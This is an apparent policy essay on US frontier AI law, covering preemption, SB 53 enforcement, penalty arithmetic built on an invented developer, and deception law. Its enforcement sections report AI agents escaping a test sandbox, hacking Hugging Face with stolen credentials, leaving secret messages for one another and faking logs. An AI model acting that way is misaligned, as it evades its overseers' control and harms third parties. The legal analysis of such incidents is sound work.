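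An executive order can't repeal a state law, as Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), pointed out soon after Trump signed the order. EPIC has since argued that the Federal Trade Commission has no power to preempt state laws either. But pressure can lead a state to change its law without a court ruling. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its AI law in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. EPIC complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements.

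In Utah the administration intervened before the state had passed a law it could challenge in court. Republican state representative Doug Fiefia had proposed HB 286, which would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and let whistleblowers sue. The bill cleared a state House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's Republican majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate. Pursuing it doesn't seem to have hurt Fiefia with voters, because in June he beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast.

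Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, the Great American AI Act, appeared in June and would have suspended for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. In July, the FRONTIER Act narrowed the preemption to transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting, but gave it no end date. States would keep their general laws, such as those on consumer protection, and their rules protecting children and governing businesses that use AI.

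Section 9 of the bill bans state rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three subjects. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois, but a state could argue that an obligation it enacted before the federal law isn't new. California could also argue that its duty to follow a framework governs conduct, not disclosure, auditing or reporting. Under a literal reading, a state couldn't require Alder to describe its filter but might still be able to require that Alder install one.

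### One duty under two kinds of preemption

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would use floor preemption. The comparison below assumes that the federal reporting duty stays as it was in July, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting every theft of model weights. The last two rules in the comparison are invented.

| State rule on reporting incidents | Section 9 as introduced | Floor preemption |
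|---|---|---|
| California's current rule: 15 days, and a theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury | Displaced | Displaced, because it is slower and covers fewer incidents |
| New York's rule from January 2027: 72 hours, with the same limit on thefts | Displaced | Displaced, because it covers fewer incidents |
| A 24-hour rule covering every theft of weights | Displaced | Survives |
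| A 24-hour rule covering only thefts that lead to death or injury | Displaced | Unclear, because it is faster but covers fewer incidents |

California would lose little here, even under full preemption. The federal duty is stricter, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and sue companies that break the federal rule, although a case brought by the US attorney general could put theirs on hold. California would lose more on misleading statements. Its ban covers Alder's boastful blog post, which the federal bill doesn't. Section 9 would probably displace that ban, leaving the state to rely on its general laws against deception. If the federal law set only a floor, California could keep its ban.

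The main weakness of a floor, shown in the bottom row of the table, is that someone has to decide whether a state rule is more protective, and a company facing a fine can always argue that it isn't. Congress could reduce disputes by telling courts to compare one requirement at a time, so that a state could keep a shorter deadline without also keeping a narrower definition. It could also name an official to tell companies and states in advance whether a state rule is more protective.

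Timing is a problem under either version. As introduced, section 9 would take effect as soon as the bill became law, but the Commerce Department would have 180 days to open its reporting channel, and large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. California's duties might lapse in the meantime. Congress could avoid this by leaving each state duty in place until its federal replacement takes effect.

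### What companies, states and safety groups want

The industry wants one set of rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, warns that inconsistent state laws are particularly expensive for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His association estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, because the association assumes companies would adopt AI faster.

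Both arguments are weak when applied to the frontier laws. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, and small businesses rarely train models with more than 10^26 operations. The laws of California, New York and Illinois are also so similar that a large developer can mostly comply with all three by following the strictest. It makes more sense to spare engineers from writing several reports about the same incident while they are still trying to stop it. A single federal form that every state had to accept would do that without weakening any of the rules.

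State legislators fear being unable to respond to new risks. In June, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter opposing the Great American AI Act's three-year freeze. They expected technology companies to use the freeze in court to strike down state laws. Fiefia, who signed the letter, said at a panel discussion in December that three years "is a lifetime in AI", according to Keith. But he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, so long as states could still deal with issues such as deepfakes, fraud and children's safety. That position is closer to the July bill's narrow preemption than his criticism suggests. He still plans to reintroduce his Utah bill. If the federal rule were a floor, the bill's 15-day reporting deadline would be replaced by the federal one, but its whistleblower protection would probably survive either version.

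Safety groups have become more supportive of the FRONTIER Act as its preemption has narrowed. Charlie Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good as written. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, backed the bill once it left states their powers over privacy and child safety, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, praised the narrower preemption and the audits but asked for further improvements, in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. ARI, another advocacy group, was less satisfied, as the title of its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) shows.

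A floor would please most of these groups, but it gives companies less reason to support the bill. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents a uniform national standard as one of the bill's main purposes. Under a floor, a company that already follows California's law would gain a federal regulator and still have to track fifty state legislatures. A frontier developer with thousands of lawyers and engineers can bear that burden, but the Republicans whose votes Trahan needs may be less willing to accept it.

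### Congress in December 2026

Congress has not passed any of these proposals. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce and science committees on 23 July, and by mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties. Obernolte has not endorsed Trahan's changes, and she may go ahead without him, according to Lau and colleagues. Her new version would also require more incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors.

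Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January will have to start again in the next one. Lieu wants his shutdown bill to pass before then. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster in the new Senate. He thinks the larger majority needed to override a veto would be much harder to reach, and expects narrower, bipartisan measures to have a better chance. Fiefia and Butler doubt that a comprehensive law will pass within a year.

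## Finding a breach, proving it and setting the penalty

Until Congress passes a law, enforcement falls mostly to state attorneys general, and as of December 2026 only California has a frontier AI law in force. That law, SB 53, took effect in January, but there appears to be no public case seeking penalties under it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face. But the title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

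Two 2026 episodes involving OpenAI suggest why an SB 53 case is hard to bring. In February a watchdog group accused the company of releasing a model without safeguards its own framework required. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and a state official decided the company didn't have to report the incident.

### How a regulator finds out

The simplest source of information about a breach is the company itself, but SB 53's incident reports are short. According to the statutory text on Counsel Stack, a report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer first decides whether an incident qualifies. If it reads the definition narrowly, it sends nothing, and the state may never know there was a decision to check. Members of the public can also report incidents, which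 helps if the victim is another company. ZwillGen notes that from January 2027 the state must publish annual reports on incidents, but these will be anonymised and aggregated, so readers won't learn which company reported what.

Employees can see test results and internal messages that outsiders can't. If a company retaliates against a protected employee, SB 53 lets her sue, but she can win only an injunction and legal fees, according to Regulatory Oversight (2025). A court might reinstate her without compensating her for the months she was out of work, unless another employment law allowed compensation. Legislators also removed contractors from the protections, according to the California State Assembly committee's analysis, and a company may well hire contractors to test its models.

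Mandatory audits won't start until 2028, and then only in Illinois. For now, outsiders mostly have to rely on what companies publish and on the damage they can see. The Midas Project, the watchdog behind the February allegation, compared OpenAI's framework with the safety report on its new model. Hugging Face found the July intruder on its own servers.

### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

When OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February, Sam Altman posted that it was the company's first to reach "high" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI promises in that framework not to release a high-risk model without safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* more cautiously said that the company was treating the model as High without "definitive evidence" that it had reached the threshold.

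OpenAI did train the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and use automated monitors to send suspicious traffic to a weaker model, according to its *Cyber Safety* page. But The Midas Project's complaint concerned safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place before release.

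OpenAI replied that it had complied with SB 53. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that the model hadn't shown such autonomy. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said it had clarified its intent in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, found no ambiguity in the same documents. Bonta's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public finding appears to have followed.

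To win a case, Bonta would first have to establish what OpenAI had promised. In contract disputes, judges often read unclear wording against the party that wrote it, which would help the state. But when a government seeks a penalty, judges often resolve doubts in the defendant's favor. OpenAI's clarification is fairly weak evidence of what the framework meant before the release. Calvin objected that the company could have updated the framework first, which is persuasive because SB 53 makes updating so easy.

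If the court accepted OpenAI's reading, Bonta would also have to prove that the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. To settle the question, the state would need its own experts and OpenAI's test records. A plaintiff normally bears the burden of proof, so the state would probably lose if the evidence remained inconclusive, unless OpenAI's framework required it to treat an uncertain result as a dangerous one.

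OpenAI has a reasonable argument that it shouldn't be penalized for being cautious. If calling a model high-risk as a precaution exposes a company to penalties, other companies will wait for proof of the risk before doing so. A regulator could be lenient about the classification and strict about the safeguards that follow from it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a company choose its own plan and change it. He is right about how little the law requires, but the public documents don't settle whether OpenAI complied.

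### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and put the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct route to the internet. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in the service that fetched software for them, then moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to their test, and broke into it using stolen credentials and other methods.

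Hugging Face detected the attack, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible. The company told California that it had learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

California's reporting duty was the only one in force, since the New York and Illinois laws hadn't taken effect. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies the definition that all three states share. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, so the hack could qualify only if a model had deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring.

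Arnold and Llerena thought that OpenAI's models had arguably done this, and outside a test designed to provoke it. They thought a materially higher catastrophic risk would be harder to show, because the incident was so far from mass injury or damage. KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running is too broad, because OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking inside a sandbox, not an escape followed by an attack on another company.

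On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. Later that month METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, reported that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log comes close to the statute's description of subverting a developer's monitoring, so the case for reporting was stronger by the end of August than when Snow spoke. A judge might also accept that an attack by about 700 cooperating agents shows a higher risk of catastrophe. But a company's lawyers could disagree in good faith, and a reporting duty shouldn't depend on winning that argument.

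The FRONTIER Act would avoid it by making any loss of control reportable. OpenAI has also asked California to toughen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held it, said it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying" with the law.

Bonta opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September covering this and other incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). In his lawsuit of 16 November, he alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how strictly it controlled its tests and failed to follow its own internal policies. He also alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.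 The company reported these cases itself, and they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out one company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

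### Who can sue, and for how much

Only California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can sue for SB 53's penalties. If he declines a case because he thinks it is too weak or too expensive, nobody else can bring it under that law. Under the FRONTIER Act, the US attorney general or any state attorney general who opted in could sue.

Public Citizen and three other organisations tried another route in November, when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under California's Unfair Competition Law. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a court order rather than money. The groups will have to show that they themselves lost money or property, which the law requires of private plaintiffs but not of Bonta.

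The maximum penalties look like this:

| Law | Maximum civil penalty | Does the maximum grow by the day? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | No daily wording |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | No daily wording |
| FRONTIER Act, most duties | $1 million per violation per day | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, disobeying an emergency order | $10 million per violation per day | Yes |
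| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation | No daily wording |

Illinois's attorney general can also seek civil penalties from large developers once that state's duties begin in 2028. California's legislators cut their maximum from $10 million before SB 53 became law. New York's original maximums were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California and New York both set the penalty by the severity of the violation, so a minor breach should cost much less than the maximum. The California clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, does not specify what counts as one violation.

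Suppose Alder, the invented developer, now earns $36.5 billion a year, or $100 million a day. It sells a model for 30 days without the filter that its framework promises. It also falsely claims in its transparency report that it followed the framework. The last row of the next table assumes that the Secretary of Commerce ordered Alder to withdraw the model and that Alder ignored the order for 30 days.

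| Law and way of counting | Calculation | Maximum penalty | Time Alder takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one broken promise and one false statement | 2 × $1m | $2m | 29 minutes |
| SB 53, if each day without the filter is a new violation | 31 × $1m | $31m | About 7½ hours |
| RAISE Act, if the false statement is a later violation | $1m + $3m | $4m | 58 minutes |
| FRONTIER Act, both violations lasting 30 days | 2 × 30 × $1m | $60m | About 14½ hours |
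| FRONTIER Act, emergency order ignored for 30 days | 30 × $10m | $300m | 3 days |

A California court would probably refuse to count each day as a separate violation under SB 53, because legislators who want daily penalties usually write "per day". New York's courts will have to decide whether a "subsequent" violation can be a second breach in the same case or must follow an earlier judgment. Under the FRONTIER Act, Alder could argue that publishing a false statement is a single act that ended the day it was published. If Alder won that argument, its maximum penalty would fall from $60 million to $31 million.

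In the earlier example, Alder could gain $60 million by releasing a model early, so a $2 million penalty is unlikely to deter it. With a 20% chance of detection, its expected loss from reputational damage was $15 million. The expected penalty had to cover the other $45 million, so the penalty itself had to exceed $225 million. If two violations ran at once, the FRONTIER Act's ordinary penalty would pass that figure on the 113th day.

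The same penalties would be a far greater burden on a smaller company. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, a $60 million penalty would equal about 44 days' revenue. Legislators could even this out by setting the maximum as a share of revenue. They would have to specify audited revenue, because the figures private AI companies give out are often unaudited "run rates", usually one recent month's sales multiplied by twelve. A company that took in $3 billion in its best month could announce a run rate of $36 billion even if it earned only $18 billion over the year.

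Counting matters even more in Bonta's lawsuit, which seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation and names two OpenAI entities. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions in the attack, and if each were a violation, the total would be at least $85 million. In deception cases, California courts have sometimes counted each misleading message, or each person who received one, as a violation. By that method, the total for a million misled customers would be $5 billion. The judge would have discretion over the number, and a company could reasonably complain that it can't predict its liability within a factor of ten thousand.

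### Why an order can matter more than a fine

Alder can pay $2 million and keep selling the model without its filter. If that model brings in a fifth of Alder's revenue, a court order to withdraw it until the filter works would cost Alder $20 million in sales each day, and Alder could end the loss only by fixing the filter. A company that disobeys a court order also risks being held in contempt, and the penalties can include further fines and, for the people responsible, jail.

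SB 53's penalty clause provides only for money. That may help explain why Bonta turned to older laws, under which a judge can order a company to change its behaviour. He wants OpenAI to monitor its systems and test its models in secure environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He also wants the company to surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct.

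A court order can also come sooner than a civil penalty, because a judge can grant a temporary injunction before trial, while penalties normally follow a judgment or settlement. This matters when the danger comes from the testing itself, since a trial could easily take longer than developing the next model. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked a court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight.

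Judges aren't well placed to design a sandbox, however. OpenAI's agents escaped through a flaw that nobody had known about, and an order to use an "adequate" testing environment would be as open to dispute as a vague framework. The court could instead require measures that an inspector can check, such as letting an outside expert attack the sandbox before each dangerous test, keeping logs where the agents can't alter them, and reporting any escape within 72 hours. Such an order would still bind only OpenAI, so Pusateri's complaint about being singled out is a good argument for a rule that covers every lab, even though it is a poor defence to the allegations.

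### Missing records, dependent auditors and small budgets

Even a strong case needs documents that the company holds. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with his office. A court can order a company to produce more, but the company can delay this for months by arguing over trade secrets. Some redactions are justified, but the usual solution is to give the state everything and redact only the public version.

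Outside investigators can fill some of the gaps if the company lets them. METR and Redwood could study the July attack only because OpenAI gave them access, and Mission Local reports that they accepted limits on what they studied. They examined the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. As a result, the public learned much more about what the agents did than about what OpenAI's managers knew, which is what a prosecutor would most want to prove.

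This doesn't suggest that METR or Redwood softened their findings, but even an honest investigator can miss the main problem if the company chooses the questions. Illinois's audit law will fix part of this, because the statute sets the questions and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer will still choose and pay its auditor, and an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to give the company the benefit of the doubt. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the FRONTIER Act would have the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, report every year on whether the licensed verification organizations were independent of the AI industry. Those reports might expose a lack of independence without correcting it. A regulator could do more by assigning the auditors itself and billing developers, although with so few qualified people it might struggle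 to find any who had never worked for the company being audited.

Government staff must then read the auditors' reports. GovTech's *DOJ Anticipates Consulting Opportunity, Developing IT Needs* reports that California's Department of Justice asked for $4.3 million to meet new mandates including SB 53, and is expected to spend about $250,000 a year on consultants. Alder would earn that $4.3 million in about an hour. Bonta has also set up a programme to build AI expertise inside his office. At the federal level, WilmerHale expects the new Congress to ask how changes in leadership and staffing have affected the capacity and independence of CAISSI, the latest name for the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. A state office with a few specialists can probably manage one large case at a time, and a company with OpenAI's resources can make that case last for years.

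## Using existing law against a company that breaks its word

No federal AI statute punishes a developer for breaking a safety promise, but older laws punish companies for misleading customers, investors and government buyers. The broadest is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in most industries. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this ban, which applies even when a promise was voluntary. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a "voluntary framework", but Anthropic could still mislead a customer by falsely claiming to follow it.

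### Proving deception

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, a representation must be likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances. It must also be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what those consumers buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, or that any particular customer lost money.

Suppose Alder, the invented developer, sells its models to banks through a web page that reads, "Independent testers approve our weapons filter before every release." It releases a new model in May, but the testers don't finish until July. The sentence stays on the page throughout.

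The FTC could easily prove that Alder made the representation, because anyone can save a copy of the page. If Alder had only announced in January that it would use testers for every release, it could argue that it meant this at the time and changed its mind in May. But Alder left the sentence up, so in May it was making a false claim about its current practice. A company could avoid making such a claim by deleting the promise before breaking it, although customers who had signed annual contracts because of the promise would have a good complaint.

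The FTC would then ask how the page's intended readers would understand the sentence. Those readers are purchasing officers at banks, who know more than the general public. Alder might point to page 40 of its safety framework, which allows an early release "in exceptional circumstances". That probably wouldn't help, because the FTC looks at the overall impression, and a reasonable buyer wouldn't search a long document for an exception to a plain sentence.

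Materiality is the hardest part. The FTC presumes that an express claim matters to customers, but Alder could try to show that banks buying a chatbot to answer mortgage questions didn't care about this promise. The FTC would look for evidence that they did, such as the banks' supplier questionnaires or sales slides comparing Alder's testing with that of its rival, Birch. If Alder had made the promise only in an essay for policymakers, the FTC would struggle to show that any customer chose Alder because of it. Many AI safety promises, including the White House accord, are aimed more at officials and voters than at buyers.

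### What the FTC can order

In 2020 the FTC accused the video-calling company Zoom of promising end-to-end encryption, which only the people in a meeting can unlock, when Zoom itself held keys that could unlock meetings. Zoom settled by accepting a 20-year consent order, which the FTC can enforce like a ruling. The order required Zoom to run a security programme, have an independent assessor check it every two years, and stop misrepresenting its security, but the FTC obtained no money.

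The FTC usually can't seek a civil penalty for an ordinary first violation of section 5. Penalties normally start when a company breaks an existing order. In 2021 the Supreme Court also took away the FTC's quickest way of winning refunds for consumers.

Facebook's case shows how large penalties can become once a company is under an order. In 2012 the company accepted a 20-year order, with outside assessments every two years, after the FTC accused it of sharing information it had told users they could keep private. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order and accepted a new one requiring an independent privacy committee on its board and regular personal certifications from Mark Zuckerberg. A similar order against an AI developer could turn the accord's outside auditor and board committee into legal duties for that company.

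The reliability of the assessments depends on the assessor. In 2017 PricewaterhouseCoopers told the FTC that Facebook's privacy controls were working, although Facebook had known since 2015 that an app developer had passed users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The order must also be specific. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring a medical laboratory to run a "reasonable" data security programme, because the order didn't specify what the laboratory had to do. An order requiring Alder to have "reasonable safeguards" could fail for the same reason, so the FTC would do better to specify the test, who runs it and the passing score.

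Alder would probably pay the FTC nothing for its first two months of deception. If it repeated the deception while under an FTC order, it could face a penalty of up to $53,088 a day at 2025 rates, or about $3.2 million over 60 days. With revenue of $100 million a day, Alder takes in that amount in 46 minutes. The FTC could seek far more by treating each misled customer as a separate violation.

### The investigation of AI developers

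On 30 September 2026 the FTC disclosed that it was investigating AI developers. According to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), a senior official described an industry-wide inquiry that included OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, which had examined safety incidents for both companies. The FTC has little power over genuine nonprofits but can demand evidence from them, so METR's inclusion doesn't mean that the agency suspects it of anything.

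On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The marketing materials could matter a great deal because they would show which safety claims the companies used to win customers. The FTC is also looking at whether the companies took reasonable precautions, which doesn't depend on what they promised.

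On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesman said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but didn't confirm whether OpenAI's executives were among them. Anthropic, which filed to sell shares to the public the same day, warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. Infobae reported that by 4 November the FTC had announced no formal action against Anthropic or OpenAI and had given no date for the testimony. No formal action appears to have followed since. Earlier FTC cases over security breaches produced billions of dollars in settlements, but an investigation can also end without any action, as Asianet Newsable's *AI Labs In Focus* points out.

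The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, thinks developers should be liable for the harm their agents do. He told Reuters that the logs showed the systems following instructions, not acting on their own. That account makes it easier to blame the developer, but it doesn't fully fit the attack on Hugging Face, because nobody seems to have told OpenAI's agents to break into another company. A case based on OpenAI's carelessness, or on what it had told customers about its controls, wouldn't depend on whether the agents were following instructions.

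### States, investors and government buyers

Every state has a law against deceiving consumers, and many of these laws closely resemble section 5. They often allow penalties for a first offence, so the FTC gains by suing alongside states. In July it joined Utah and California in suing the telehealth company Hims & Hers, which allegedly shared patients' health information with Meta and Snap despite promising privacy. Five more states joined in November, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Blog Updates* (2026), and the case is still pending. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack is one of several involving AI. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection law in mid-October over claims that ChatGPT harms minors.

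| Law | Whom the company misled | Must the plaintiff prove knowledge or recklessness? | Who can sue | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, section 5 | Customers | No | FTC | An order, with penalties usually only for breaking it |
| State consumer law | Customers | Usually not | Attorneys general and, in many states, customers | Orders, penalties and refunds |
| Securities fraud (Rule 10b-5) | Investors | Yes | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and investors | Penalties or damages |
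| Securities Act, section 11 | Buyers of newly registered shares | Not against the company | Those buyers | Damages based on the fall in the share price |
| False Claims Act | Federal agencies | Yes | Justice Department and whistleblowers | Three times the government's loss, plus penalties |

Securities law becomes more important when a developer sells shares to the public. Anthropic's filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The company says it can't guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate, NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports. Warnings like this protect a company if its safeguards later fail, but not if it presents a problem that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors pursue a claim against Alphabet on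 that basis, because its filings had described security flaws as a risk after Google had already found one. If Alder's prospectus warned that its filter "could" fail when engineers knew it had been off for a month, investors could make the same argument.

A prospectus can also narrow what a company has said elsewhere. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will keep its embedded evaluators but won't slow down unless the whole industry does. An investor who hoped for a unilateral slowdown after reading Amodei's September essay would therefore find it hard to claim that Anthropic misled him. It would be much riskier for the company to end METR's access while still telling investors that METR has it.

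Investors are an odd group to rely on for public safety, though, because they can recover money only when a false statement costs them money. Skipping a safety test may raise profits for years. If Alder's share price never falls, its investors have no loss to recover, even if the model was dangerous.

The False Claims Act protects the government as a customer. Suppose Alder sells a federal agency a $40 million service under a contract that requires the filter, then sends invoices knowing the filter is off. If the service was worth $10 million less without it, Alder could owe three times that, or $30 million, plus a penalty for each false invoice. If the Justice Department took over the case, the employee who brought it could receive between $4.5 million and $7.5 million, a much stronger reason to come forward than California's SB 53 offers.

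But the requirement has to matter to the agency. In 2016 the Supreme Court held that if the government keeps paying despite knowing about a violation, that is strong evidence that the requirement wasn't material. An agency in a hurry to use the model might keep paying. A promise that Alder made only to the public, and not in the contract, would be even harder to use. Agencies could fix this by copying specific safety promises into their contracts.

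### The Super Intelligence Force

The Trump administration has centred its AI safety policy on existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best way to guarantee safety was to make AI's creators "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026). On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former SEC chairman, heads the group. Its other leaders are Ferguson, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office (Townhall, *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar*, 2026). The group must report to the president within 120 days, by 1 February 2027.

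On 9 October it told AI companies to report incidents with their models and repair any harm, and warned that it would not tolerate delays. Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. No federal frontier AI law requires such reports, so a company that stayed silent would risk angering the government more than it would risk a specific penalty. Clayton seems to want a firmer requirement. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), he cited another Anthropic incident, in which agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, to explain why the group was considering mandatory reporting. He said of products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible."

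Kupor has said the group would write standards for developers based on existing civil and criminal law, and work with the Justice Department, the FTC and the SEC to enforce them (The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the 'Super Intelligence' task force will push AI*). In an interview described in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he also said he wants the government to be able to verify companies' safety claims, and suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials checked compliance. He didn't say which law would require a company to let the auditors in.

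Liability for harm could reach companies that deception law misses, because a victim doesn't have to show that the company broke a promise. But existing laws assume a human wrongdoer. The main federal hacking law requires intent, which is hard to attribute to a company whose AI agent did something nobody asked for. It may also be unclear whether to blame the developer or the business using the model. According to Stanciuc, law professor Gabriel Weil told Bloomberg that an agent might do something a person could be prosecuted for, and that current law might hold nobody responsible.

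His warning applies most strongly to criminal cases. In a civil suit for negligence, a victim like Hugging Face would have to prove only that the developer was careless, although courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. Two proposals in Congress would make such suits easier. Stanciuc reports that a proposal from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable for failing to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, while a draft from Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

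Clayton compares his approach to aviation, where he says the government promoted flying and safety together, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The comparison supports a new law better than it supports relying on old ones, because in 1926 Congress passed a statute under which officials licensed pilots and certified aircraft. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, distrusts new AI rules for a different reason. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she argues that the companies' own proposals, such as immunity from collusion laws and a regulator just for AI, would free them from ordinary law. Her argument is a good reason to keep existing liability when Congress writes a new statute, but it doesn't show that existing liability is enough.

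### Companies that promise little or nothing

A ban on deception poses little risk to a holdout like Birch as long as the company says nothing about its model's safety. The FTC could still sue if Birch advertised its model as "rigorously tested", or announced that the model had passed two tests without mentioning that it had failed a third.

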